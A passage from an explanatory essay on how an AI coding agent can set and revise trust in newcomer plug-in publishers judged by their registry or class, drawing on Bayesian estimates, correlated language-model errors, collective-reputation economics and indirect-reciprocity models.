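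### Joint limits for a class

Limits on individual newcomers don't limit the total loss if many newcomers arrive together. Suppose the receiver allows each newcomer one plug-in whose result isn't yet known, and twenty newcomers from the registry each supply one. Each failure costs $500. If each plug-in has an independent 4% chance of failing, the expected loss is $400, and the chance of five or more failures is about one in a thousand. Now suppose all twenty newcomers used the same build tool, and there is a 4% chance that a flaw in the tool has ruined every plug-in. The expected loss is still $400, but there is a 4% chance of losing $10,000.

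A joint limit prevents this. If the receiver allows the registry's newcomers only four unresolved plug-ins between them, and stops accepting more if those fail, the shared flaw costs it $2,000 instead of $10,000. The expected loss falls from $400 to $80, because the first four results show what would happen with the other sixteen.

A joint limit should cover agents that are likely to fail for the same reason, and this class may differ from the one used for the estimate. For example, publishers from several registries may all use the same language model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy dependence on a few underlying models could cause cascading failures, but they offer no measurements of their own.

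In the extreme case, one party operates all the newcomers. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits the total loss they can cause without determining which identities belong together. Each agent extends trust links of limited value to others, and a payment goes through only if chains of these links have enough unused capacity to cover it. If honest agents have extended two links worth $10 each to an attacker's identities, they can't lose more than $20 at any one time. The attacker can create thousands more identities that vouch for each other, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of those two links.

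A payment reserves capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and adds a new link from the buyer to the seller, while a bad report destroys the capacity. A new seller gets its first capacity by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. This capacity comes from a fixed budget that a trusted member has set aside for newcomers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions and on artificial payments. With up to 10,000 fake identities, honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that the software enforces the limit, but the limit covers only the money that buyers pay. A receiver that pays $10 for a plug-in can still lose $500 to it, so the coding agent's joint limit has to count the possible damage, not the price.

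### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues combine several of these terms in what they call "graduated authority". Agents that have earned little trust are subject to mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. A sudden fall in reputation cancels an agent's permissions.

An agent's access also depends on the stakes of the task. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can get standing permissions because it belongs to an organisation or holds a current safety certificate, a form of class-level trust. In fields such as health care, it gets access only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues also let short, low-risk tasks skip the whole procedure, because the effort of checking could exceed the value of the work.

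The admission threshold supports this division, because a class record needs many members before it can justify high stakes. Suppose bad publishers succeed 20% of the time and good ones always succeed. By the same reasoning that gave 0.927, a receiver that has seen N publishers, none of them bad, estimates a newcomer's chance of success at 1 − 0.8/(N + 2). This estimate passes the threshold for a $500 loss after 39 publishers. For a $10,000 loss the threshold is 0.999, which requires about 800 publishers, again with none bad. Few receivers will have a record like that, so most need evidence about the particular newcomer or its work when the stakes are high.

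Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a reputation system with a "policy engine" that sets terms based on an agent's own record on the relevant kind of task. The terms cover which jobs the agent gets, how much access it has to data and tools, and how thoroughly its work is checked. The agent also puts up a deposit that it can lose for poor performance, and a violation leads to stricter checks on later jobs. For newcomers, they suggest larger deposits, demonstration tasks, or jobs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. Their design doesn't use class records, but a receiver could use one to set the terms, for example by asking for a smaller deposit from members of a registry with few failures.

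Neither group tested its proposal. Chishti and colleagues work through one imagined marketplace, and Tomašev and colleagues present a framework without an experiment. Both leave open how large the caps and deposits should be.

### The burden on honest newcomers

Strict terms also burden newcomers that have done nothing wrong. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a receiver can err by admitting an attacker or by shutting out legitimate agents. If the coding agent refuses 100 newcomers from the registry, it turns away 96 sound plug-ins to avoid four bad ones. When it can't inspect them, refusing is in its own interest, because it gives up $960 to avoid losing $2,000. But the 96 honest publishers get no chance to build a record, and the next receiver will refuse them for the same reason.

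Burnett and colleagues call a system in this state "paralysed". They simulated 40 receivers and 500 sources in temporary groups that broke up after five rounds. Receivers that relied on trust alone gained an average of 1.8 units per interaction. Those that could also pay to monitor a source's effort gained about 2.4, and those that could also use the source's concern for its reputation as an incentive gained about 3.6. Monitoring was common at first and declined as receivers learned about their partners, but it never stopped because new agents kept arriving.

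These results support starting with strict terms and relaxing them later. However, in the simulation a success earned the receiver 12 units and a failure lost it only 1. Even if the receiver paid the source 3 units whatever the outcome, it would gain from any source that succeeded more than about 31% of the time. The plug-in case is very different because its failures are rare and serious.

The simulated receivers may also have monitored too much. They valued monitoring by how much one more good or bad result would change the expected value of their next dealing. This measure counts results that would not change the receiver's decision, even though such results have no value for making it.

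In real markets, receivers may instead test too little. The first receiver to try a newcomer takes the risk, but the resulting record helps everyone, so each would rather wait for another to go first. Sharing the cost of inspection would help. If the registry inspects each plug-in once for $5 and 100 receivers rely on the result, each one's share is five cents. This lowers the threshold from 0.917 to 0.834, low enough to admit the claimants at 0.884 when one in ten is an impostor. But a bad plug-in that passes could reach all 100 receivers, so the registry should release new plug-ins to a few of them first.

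When receivers can't share inspections, restricted permissions and probation limits are usually easier on honest newcomers than deposits or delays. A colour theme works just as well without access to passwords, and a probation limit ends once the newcomer has a record. A deposit penalises careful publishers for occasional honest bugs, and some can't afford one. The hardest case is an honest newcomer with a password manager, because restricting the password manager's access would make it useless and a single theft could cost far more than $500. The receiver may have to refuse it unless somebody can inspect it very well.

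## Revising trust after the results come in

Suppose the coding agent admits the newcomer under a probation limit, and ten of the newcomer's plug-ins have now run for a month. The coding agent has to decide how much weight to give these results relative to the class record, and what they imply about the registry's other publishers.

### From the class record to the individual record

In the hierarchical beta model, the newcomer's n results get a weight of n/(n + k) in the estimate, and the class mean gets the rest. In a registry with k = 21, ten results get a weight of 0.32, and the newcomer's record starts to outweigh the class mean at the 22nd result. In the mixed registry, where k is about 0.27, the first result gets a weight of 0.79. A fixed rule, such as ignoring the class mean after five results, would drop it too early in the first registry and too late in the mixed one.

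Results from a different kind of task deserve less weight, and so do old results once the publisher changes hands or moves its agent to a new model. The receiver can do this by shrinking the old counts. Suppose a publisher whose 100 plug-ins have all been sound changes its agent's model, and the receiver counts those 100 results as ten. With k = 21 and a class mean of 0.96, the estimate drops only from 0.993 to 0.973. But one failure would now lower it to 0.943, compared with 0.985 if the receiver had kept the full record.

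### Shared and individual causes

The newcomer's results also affect the estimate for the next newcomer. In the mixed registry, the receiver had seen one bad publisher in twenty and expected 2/22 of publishers to be bad. If the newcomer is also bad, that expected share rises to 3/23, and the estimate for the next publisher's first plug-in falls from 0.927 to 0.896. Estimates for members with 50 sound plug-ins of their own hardly change.

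That calculation assumes that publishers fail independently. The drop should be much larger if the failure has a cause that other members share, so the receiver needs to ask what went wrong and who else it could affect. A defect in a language model, a build tool or the registry's review process is a reason to doubt every publisher that relies on it. If a thief steals one publisher's signing key, or one operator decides to sell its users' data, the failure is only weak evidence about other publishers. It may still matter, because the theft could expose a weakness in how the registry protects keys, and the registry did admit the dishonest operator.

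As with joint limits, the relevant class of agents may span several registries. If a build tool has a flaw, the receiver should lower its trust in every agent that uses the tool and leave its trust in the others unchanged.

Often the receiver sees the failure before it knows the cause. Suppose every publisher in the registry uses the same build tool, and there is a 1% chance that the current version has a flaw. If it does, half of the plug-ins built with it fail. If it doesn't, 4% fail, each for reasons of its own. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tool is to blame:

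(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.04) = 0.112

The table shows how further evidence changes this probability and the estimate for a plug-in from another publisher.

| What the receiver knows | Probability of a flawed tool | Estimate for another publisher's plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed yet | 1% | 0.955 |
| One plug-in failed | 11% | 0.908 |
| Plug-ins from two publishers failed | 61% | 0.678 |
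| One failed, then four from other publishers were sound | 0.9% | 0.956 |
| One failed, and the tool caused it | 100% | 0.500 |
| One failed, and a stolen key caused it | 1% | 0.955 |

A second failure damages trust in the group far more than the first, but only if it comes from a different publisher, because two unrelated failures would be a coincidence. Two failures by the same publisher could simply mean that the publisher is careless.

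After one failure, finding the cause is valuable because it would move the receiver's trust from 0.908 to either 0.500 or 0.955. Reading the failed plug-in's code may be better than waiting for four more results, each of which could be another stolen password.

### Errors that language models share

The 1% in this example is an assumption. For agents that run on language models, researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

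In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42% in the larger collection, compared with 13% for random choice, and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 33%.

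Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the larger collection. Accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A receiver that drops one developer after a failure and moves to an equally capable competitor may therefore reduce its risk less than it expects.

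These percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures joint failure directly. Fifteen frontier models all failed on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) and on 6 of 200 harder ones (3.0%). This was far more than their average pairwise correlation predicted, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. The counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A receiver that spreads its risk over several models should still expect all of them to fail together on some tasks.

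A model's exact identity seems to predict shared errors better than its family does. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates on four datasets. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated when the different models came from the same family. Kim and colleagues did find that the company mattered, but the effect was small enough that a study of about 15 models could miss it.

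Shared errors also weaken the checks a receiver might run after a failure. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. An inspector that runs on the publisher's model could miss a bug for the same reason the publisher did.

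Asking a panel of models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

A mix of strong and weak models may give more independent opinions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. However, the weaker models were less accurate on this test, and the most independent panel's vote was not always the most accurate.

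*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between the models doesn't come from shared flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

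Code is closer to the plug-in case than exam questions are. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits an old method in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still produced versions that failed on the same inputs, so people share errors too. With coding agents, voting was more reliable on average than a single version, so at least some of the agents' faults were not shared. If two publishers' plug-ins have the same bug, the task may be easy to get wrong, and the receiver shouldn't blame their common model without checking.

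These studies are good evidence that models' honest mistakes have shared causes, often across developers. They don't show the same for theft, since none of them tested whether models behave dishonestly together.

### Spillover in markets

Buyers in human markets face the same question after a scandal. In September 2008, the public learned that Chinese companies had sold infant formula and other milk products containing melamine, an industrial chemical. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used the scandal to measure how much one firm's failure harms others from the same country. They combined customs records for individual firms and products with the government's inspection reports to compare, before and after the scandal, firms with contaminated products, firms that inspectors had cleared, and firms that nobody had inspected.

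The export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national industrial trend. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, a fall of about 54%. Other statistical methods give estimates of 50% to 74% for uncontaminated products.

Firms that had passed inspection did no better than firms that had never been inspected, which suggests that a certificate may not protect honest members of a disgraced group. But few exporters had passed inspection, and the estimates for them have wide margins of error, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

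Some of the spillover was probably reasonable, because dairies that buy milk from many small suppliers can share a contaminated source. Bai and colleagues found that the structure of the supply chain affected the spillover. Even so, an inspection that found no melamine should have restored some trust. Buyers may have doubted the inspectors, who belonged to the same government that had failed to prevent the contamination. Or they may not have known which firms were clean, because foreign news reports usually didn't name the contaminated firms, while Chinese reports usually did. The spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about which firms were involved.

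New firms suffered more than established ones. The beta model would predict this, since trust in a firm with a long record of its own depends less on the class mean. Newcomers to a class therefore lose most when another member fails, although they had the least to do with the failure.

The 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal is a clearer case of one company's choice. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 sales in the United States, worth $5.2 billion, because of the scandal. They attribute most of this to damaged reputation. Buyers' move away from diesel added to the loss, while customers switching from Volkswagen to its German rivals partly offset it. The estimates depend on a model of what buyers would have bought without the scandal.

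A buyer might have suspected that other German carmakers had the same difficulty meeting diesel standards and the same temptation to cheat. That shared cause is possible, but nationality is a crude way to identify the cars it might affect, because it leaves out diesel cars from other countries and includes German petrol cars.

Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why observers judge firms in an industry together. The firms use similar technology and methods, outsiders often can't tell them apart, and people overestimate how typical an extreme event is. In their example, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25% after BP's Gulf oil spill. It is reasonable to suspect other oil companies because they use similar methods, or because it is too hard to find out how they differ. The vividness of the spill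 is not evidence about any other company, and a receiver that keeps count of results can avoid being swayed by it.

### Six models and an unreliable teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether language-model agents revise trust sensibly when a partner fails, using a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes when an agent volunteers the complete password. An agent can see who supports an answer but not the answer itself, unless it pays a coin to check the puzzle. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

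Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth, D, followed a script that determined when it was wrong. Chen counted the checks the agents made per game and compared this number with the count for a version of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games. Fewer checks than this baseline meant that the agents had learned to trust. Chen also recorded what share of the checks went to D's puzzle.

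When D was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. GPT-5.4-mini cut back only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

The models reacted differently after D failed in the first game. Over the reliable games that followed, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% at baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Chen reports that the two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, checked the whole team again. The figures support this for Opus. It checked D roughly three times as often as when D never failed, and its checks of the other teammates rose from about 1.2 to 1.6 per game. Those teammates had done nothing wrong, so the extra checks on them were spillover from D's failure. The claim is weaker for Sonnet, which made about as many checks after the early failure (2.19 per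 game) as when D never failed (2.20).

Chen also varied when the failures happened. The table gives the results for the two Claude models, counting only games in which D was right.

| Games in which D failed | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share aimed at D | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
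| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

The agents suspected D much more after two failures in a row at the start than after two failures four games apart, even though one of the spaced failures was more recent. They made almost the same number of checks in both cases, but the consecutive failures changed whom they checked.

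Chen attributes this to the agents' memory, which they carry from game to game as a running summary. Two failures in a row fit the simple story that D is unreliable better than two scattered ones usually do. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. One test would be to give the agents a plain table of results instead. The effect may also depend as much on first impressions as on clustering. When the two failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D than when they were spaced, though the three games before D had failed pull that average down.

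The models treated a cluster of failures as more serious than the same number spread out. A receiver that only counted failures would ignore their order, and one that looked for causes might treat a cluster as less serious, because a single outage or bad update can produce several failures in a row and then be over. If agents in real use behave like the models, a publisher that fixes a bad update within a day could face suspicion long afterwards.

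Each condition had only five or ten runs, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen doesn't list the difference between clustered and spaced failures among the statistically significant results. Hesitating also lowers an agent's score in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, had the lowest score in every condition, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. A coding agent that declines a plug-in can usually write the code itself, so it can be more cautious. D was also a known teammate, so testing how agents treat strangers from a culprit's group would take a separate scandal experiment with language-model agents.

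### The missing-evidence trap

A receiver that trusts a class too much will learn from the failures as it keeps accepting the class's artifacts, but if it trusts the class too little and stops accepting them, it never sees the results that would prove it wrong.

Suppose 80% of a class's artifacts are sound, but the receiver doesn't know this. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, tries three artifacts, and will continue only if its estimate is at least 0.5. With one failure, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and it continues. With two, the estimate is 0.4, and it refuses the class from then on. The chance of two or more failures in three is

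3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

About one receiver in ten will therefore permanently reject a good class. If the others keep applying the rule after every new result, a few more will reject the class after a later bad run of results, raising the total to about 13%. A receiver that applies the rule from the first artifact has a 25% chance of permanently rejecting a good class, mostly because a single failure at the start is enough to cause rejection.

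The right threshold is an estimate of 0.5 when a bad artifact costs as much as a sound one gains. If both amounts are $10, each artifact from this class is worth $6 on average, and a trapped receiver forgoes that $6 each time it refuses an artifact.

Official bans can have the same effect. After the melamine scandal, more than a dozen countries banned Chinese dairy products. Singapore lifted its ban in 2009, but the European Union kept its ban until 2015 and India kept its ban until 2017. While a ban lasts, consumers in the country that imposed it produce no new evidence about whether the products have become safe. A class's bad reputation can also last because its members lose their reason to behave well, and then the receiver's low estimate may be correct.

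#### Occasional trials

The receiver can keep accepting a small share of artifacts, say one in twenty, as trials from a class it has rejected. After one success and two failures, a single sound trial brings the estimate back to 0.5. In the class that is 80% sound, reaching 0.5 takes 1.7 trials on average, or about 33 offers.

If the class really is bad, the trials cost money. With a success rate of 20%, each trial loses $6 on average, or 30 cents per offer. That is a small price for the chance to recover $6 per offer. But the risk would be too high for a password manager that could cost $500, so trials should be limited to artifacts that can do little harm. Their results are then weaker evidence about the dangerous artifacts. When even a restricted trial is too risky, the receiver can pay to inspect an artifact without installing it, which provides evidence without exposing any passwords.

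#### Pooled reports

Receivers can also share their results. If ten of them each try three artifacts and combine the outcomes before deciding, the chance that they estimate a class's success rate at below 50% when it is actually 80% falls from 10% to about one in 20,000.

It matters a great deal when the receivers start sharing a score. If all ten instead follow a shared score from the start, and it drops below 0.5 after the first three reports, nobody tries the class again. The chance of this is still 10%, but now it affects all ten receivers at once. A pool therefore needs some members who are willing to test a class despite its poor score. It also needs protection from false reports, and its members have to agree on what counts as a failure and share the burden of testing.

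#### Expiry of old records

Finally, the receiver can delete results after a set time. In the example, a receiver that clears its records every year tries three more artifacts each January. A run of bad luck then makes it turn away a good class for one year instead of permanently. If the class is bad, each year's trials lose $18 on average.

Letting old results fade gradually works less well here. Suppose each result's weight, w, shrinks towards zero. After one success and two failures, the estimate is (1 + w)/(2 + 3w), which rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it, so the receiver stays in the trap. Fading works only if the receiver's estimate with no evidence is above its threshold, or if the receiver eventually rounds small weights down to zero.

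Expiring old results discards good evidence along with bad. If every result loses 10% of its weight each time a new one arrives, even a thousand results count for no more than ten new ones. A receiver that needs an estimate of 0.98 before it installs anything unchecked can't reach it with so little evidence unless its initial estimate is very optimistic. Fixed expiry dates also let a dishonest publisher wait until its failures disappear.

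It makes more sense to let a record expire once its cause is gone. If the developer replaces a flawed build tool, failures caused by the flaw no longer predict much about plug-ins built with the new version, and the receiver can discount them immediately. A theft by the publisher's owner should stay on the record while that person is in charge. The receiver must therefore store the cause of each failure along with the result, and keep looking for the cause when it isn't obvious.

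## How judging by class changes the members' behaviour

The estimates so far treat each publisher's quality as fixed. But publishers choose how carefully to work, based partly on how receivers will judge them. If receivers look only at the registry's record, a publisher has less reason to protect its own record.

### Sharing the cost of misconduct

Suppose proper testing costs a publisher $50 per plug-in. When a publisher skips it, receivers trust the registry less, and its members together lose an average of $1,000 in future business. If receivers can't tell which publisher was careless, the members share the loss equally.

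If a registry's five members split a $1,000 loss equally, skipping the test would save a careless publisher $50 but lose it $200, so it tests. In a registry of 500, skipping the test saves the publisher $50 and loses it only $2, while the other 499 members together lose $998. If all 500 skip the test for this reason, each saves $50 and loses $1,000.

The example assumes that a bad plug-in does the same total damage in both registries. This is reasonable if receivers judge each registry by its average, because one bad plug-in moves the larger registry's average a hundredth as much but affects a hundred times as many members.

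Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, derive the same result for firms in a market. They start from a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. That model assumes buyers can see what each firm does. If buyers see only the industry's average, a firm pays the full cost of behaving well and gets 1/n of the reward, where n is the number of firms. In their worked example, each firm's level of care a satisfies

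a − φ/n = α/(1 + a)

where φ is how much buyers value good conduct and α is how much the firm itself does. With φ = 1 and α = 0.75, a monopolist chooses a level of 1.32, one of five firms chooses 0.65, and one of 500 chooses 0.50, which is what its own conscience would produce without any reward from buyers. Competition therefore weakens the reputational motive but leaves the firm's own ethics alone. This is a theoretical result, and Baland and Ferroni don't test it on data.

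Complete anonymity is an extreme case. Suppose receivers sometimes trace a bad plug-in to its publisher, which then bears the whole $1,000. In the registry of 500, testing becomes worthwhile for a publisher once the chance of being traced exceeds about 4.8%. Even an incomplete record of individual publishers can therefore do a lot to restore the incentive to test, as long as receivers respond to it.

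### Tirole's model

Whether receivers respond to individual records depends on what they think of the group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993; journal version 1996) models how individual and group reputations interact. Its main example is corruption, but the model also fits the registry.

There are three types of publisher. Honest ones never cheat, dishonest ones always do, and opportunists cheat when they benefit from it. Some publishers leave each month, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them.

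Each publisher deals with a new receiver every month. The receiver may find out that the publisher has cheated at least once, but it can miss this, so a cheat can have a clean record. It also doesn't know how long the publisher has been a member. It then chooses between two arrangements, such as full access and restricted permissions for a plug-in. Full access is worth more to the receiver than restricted permissions if the publisher behaves well, and less if it cheats, so the receiver grants full access only when good conduct is likely enough.

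Suppose 40% of publishers are honest, 10% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists. One in ten leaves each month, and a receiver has a 50% chance of discovering past cheating and requires 80% confidence before granting full access. At any time, about 55% of the publishers that always cheat have a clean record, including those that have just arrived.

If opportunists behave honestly, the probability that a publisher with a clean record will do so is

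0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 0.94

and receivers grant it full access. If opportunists cheat, the probability is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55) = 0.55

and receivers restrict everyone.

An opportunist earns $10 a month more with full access than with restricted access, and cheating brings in an extra $4 a month. It values a dollar next month at 85 cents today, partly because it may have left by then. When receivers trust clean records, cheating gains the opportunist $4 now but carries a 50% risk of losing $10 next month, an expected loss worth $4.25 today, so it stays honest. When receivers restrict everyone, a clean record brings no benefit, so the opportunist cheats. Both situations are steady states, meaning that nobody has a reason to change, so the same publishers with the same temptations can be mostly trustworthy or mostly corrupt.

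#### Why newcomers inherit distrust

Tirole then supposes that a group in the good state suffers a single shock, a month in which cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. In this version of the model, a second offence is no easier to discover than the first, so an opportunist that has cheated once has no further reputation to lose and keeps cheating.

These offenders gradually leave. But even if every opportunist that joins later behaves honestly, receivers won't have 80% confidence in a clean record until the eighth month after the shock. An opportunist that joins in the first month would gain $4 a month by cheating, starting immediately. It would also lose an average of $5 a month, but only from the eighth month on, and the delay reduces the value of that loss to $1.60, so it cheats. Opportunists that join the next month also cheat, because the latest cheats have replaced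 those that left and the wait is at least as long. The group therefore stays corrupt even after everyone involved in the original shock has gone.

A short crackdown doesn't help. If the registry makes cheating unprofitable for one month, the wait for trust is one month shorter and the delayed loss is worth $1.89, still less than $4. In this example the crackdown has to last six months, and even then it works only if publishers and receivers expect trust to return. Tirole stresses that he has only an example of corruption rising more easily than it falls, not a general proof.

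The result depends on receivers not knowing who is new. If the registry published reliable joining dates, receivers could judge this month's newcomers separately from the old offenders. If the opportunists among the newcomers behaved well, nine newcomers in ten would behave well, which is enough for full access. Recovery would then be possible but not certain, because receivers could also expect the new opportunists to cheat and turn out to be right.

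### Changing conditions

Tirole's model assumes that an offender can never clear its record and that conditions return to normal after the shock. Levin's *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (2009) changes both assumptions. Each worker has a good or bad record that can change after every job, and the cost of effort drifts at random. Employers pay according to the effort they expect.

The value of a good record depends on what other workers do. Levin gives the example of a doctor sued for malpractice. Doctors try hard to avoid a lawsuit if patients think that only careless doctors get sued, because being sued is then very damaging. They have less reason to try if patients think that lawsuits are common and a poor guide to a doctor's quality.

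If the cost of effort is constant, there can be up to three steady states: every capable worker makes an effort, none does, or only those with a good record to protect do. If the cost varies, Levin finds a single equilibrium, because at some point the cost becomes so low or so high that workers' choices no longer depend on what they expect of others. Workers know these extremes can occur, which limits how optimistic or pessimistic they can reasonably be about others when the cost is in between. The proof also requires some restrictions on workers' strategies and on pay.

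In this equilibrium, a group with a good reputation keeps working even when the cost is high enough to stop a group with a bad one. For example, publishers in a respected registry might test their plug-ins until the cost of testing rises to $60, while those in a disreputable registry don't start until it falls below $20. At $40, only the respected registry's publishers test. Cutting the cost from $60 to $40 wouldn't get the disreputable registry's publishers to test, but cutting it to $15 would.

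This is more hopeful than Tirole's trap, since a large enough improvement always works. It also suggests that a lack of response to a modest subsidy doesn't mean the group's members are incapable of better work.

### Low expectations that come true

In Coate and Loury's 1993 model of discrimination, as Levin describes it, low expectations can cause poor conduct without any past scandal. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers see only a noisy sign of whether they have it. If employers expect few workers in a group to be skilled, the sign makes little difference to pay. Workers in that group then have little reason to acquire the skill, so few do, as employers expected.

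Suppose 60% of a registry's publishers could learn secure programming for $20 each, and the rest can't learn it at any price. A trained publisher passes a receiver's test 90% of the time and an untrained one 30% of the time. The receiver pays $100 multiplied by the probability that the publisher is trained.

If the receiver expects 60% to have trained, it pays about $82 after a pass and $18 after a fail. Training raises the chance of a pass by 60 percentage points, so it is worth about $38, and everyone who can learn does. If the receiver expects nobody to have trained, it attributes every pass to luck and pays nothing, so nobody trains. Either expectation turns out to be accurate once publishers respond to it.

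Tirole points out that this trap doesn't require a shared reputation, since a single worker dealing with a single employer could fall into it. The group matters because employers may expect different things from different groups, so two registries with equally able publishers could end up with very different records.

#### Fairness and accuracy

A careful publisher gets worse terms when others in its registry have behaved badly. This seems unfair even if the receiver has the registry's failure rate exactly right. Penn Today's *Does stereotyping impact cooperative behavior?* gives the example of a bank that judges a keen weightlifter's loan application by the reputation of weightlifters. He may get a better deal than his finances justify if the bank thinks weightlifters are disciplined, or a worse one if it has a low opinion of them.

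The usual defence of judging by class is that it is more accurate. A receiver that ignores a real difference between classes will accept more bad plug-ins, refuse more sound ones, or both. Some of the harm falls on careful publishers in the better class, who get worse terms than their class's record supports. The receiver also has a duty to its own users, who didn't agree to risk their passwords to give every publisher an equal chance.

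The accuracy of a group's record is a good defence of using it in a single decision about a newcomer, because the receiver has to use some base rate and an inaccurate one isn't obviously fairer. It is a much weaker defence of the general practice. In Coate and Loury's model, the receiver's low expectation partly causes the poor record that supports it, so the record's accuracy doesn't show that the group deserved its treatment.

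The complaint is also more serious when members did not choose the class. A programmer can't change her nationality as easily as a publisher can leave a careless registry for a better one. In either case, the receiver can reduce the unfairness by offering newcomers restricted trials and quickly giving weight to their own results. This also gives members of a distrusted class a reason to do good work.

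### Strangers who help on reputation

In the models so far, members work for pay or better access. In models of indirect reciprocity, people help strangers because a good reputation will bring them help from others later. In the standard game, a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b, and the two never meet again. A publisher that tests a free plug-in for strangers is in a similar position to the donor. Onlookers judge the donor, and future donors act on that judgement. The models differ in what happens when donors judge recipients by their group.

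#### In-group favouritism

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models people who know the individual reputations of members of their own group but judge an outsider only by the reputation of the outsider's group. The groups are infinitely large, so one member's conduct has no effect on how outsiders treat the group.

A member's own good conduct therefore pays off only within the group. If a share r of all encounters are between members of the same group, cooperation can be stable only when

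b × r > c

When a quarter of encounters are within the group, members have an incentive to help only if the recipient gains more than four times what the helper gives up. This is the most extreme form of the free-rider problem in the 500-member registry, and the members' only incentive comes from their dealings with each other.

Masuda searched all 65,536 combinations of a rule for action and a set of rules for judging others. In the stable combinations where members always help one another, they help outsiders always, half the time or never, depending on the combination. With b = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.25, the average payoffs per round are 8, 5 and 2 respectively, so favouring one's own group leaves everyone worse off.

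The outcome depends on how people judge a donor who refuses to help an outsider in good standing. If the donor's own group overlooks the refusal, members can refuse all outsiders without losing their reputation within the group. Full cooperation requires that the group condemn such refusals and that outsiders lower the group's reputation in response. When everyone has to use the same standard for all encounters, only full cooperation remains stable.

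Masuda's analysis shows which arrangements would last once they exist, but not how a group would reach one, and it assumes that everyone shares the same rules for judging. It implies that telling members to be kinder to outsiders won't work for long unless their own group also starts to judge them by how they treat outsiders.

#### Large groups and negative stereotypes

Members of a group may not keep individual records of each other's dealings with outsiders. In Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, a player knows the people in a small social circle individually and judges everyone else by the average behaviour of their group. The probability that the player helps a member of a group is

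p = s × (k/n) + r

where n is the number of the group's members that the player deals with and k is how many of them helped last time. Here r is the player's basic willingness to help, and s is how strongly the player responds to the group's conduct. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype positive if players help members of the group more than half the time. When the recipient gains 20 times what the helper gives up, stereotypes stay positive if each player deals with no more than about 50 members of the group. At five times, the limit is about 10, though in both cases the whole group can be much larger.

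Large groups do worse because players can punish a defector only by helping the whole group less, so the defector bears a small part of the punishment and innocent members bear the rest. The exact limits depend on the simulation's settings, such as how often players copy members of other groups, so they don't show how large a registry should be.

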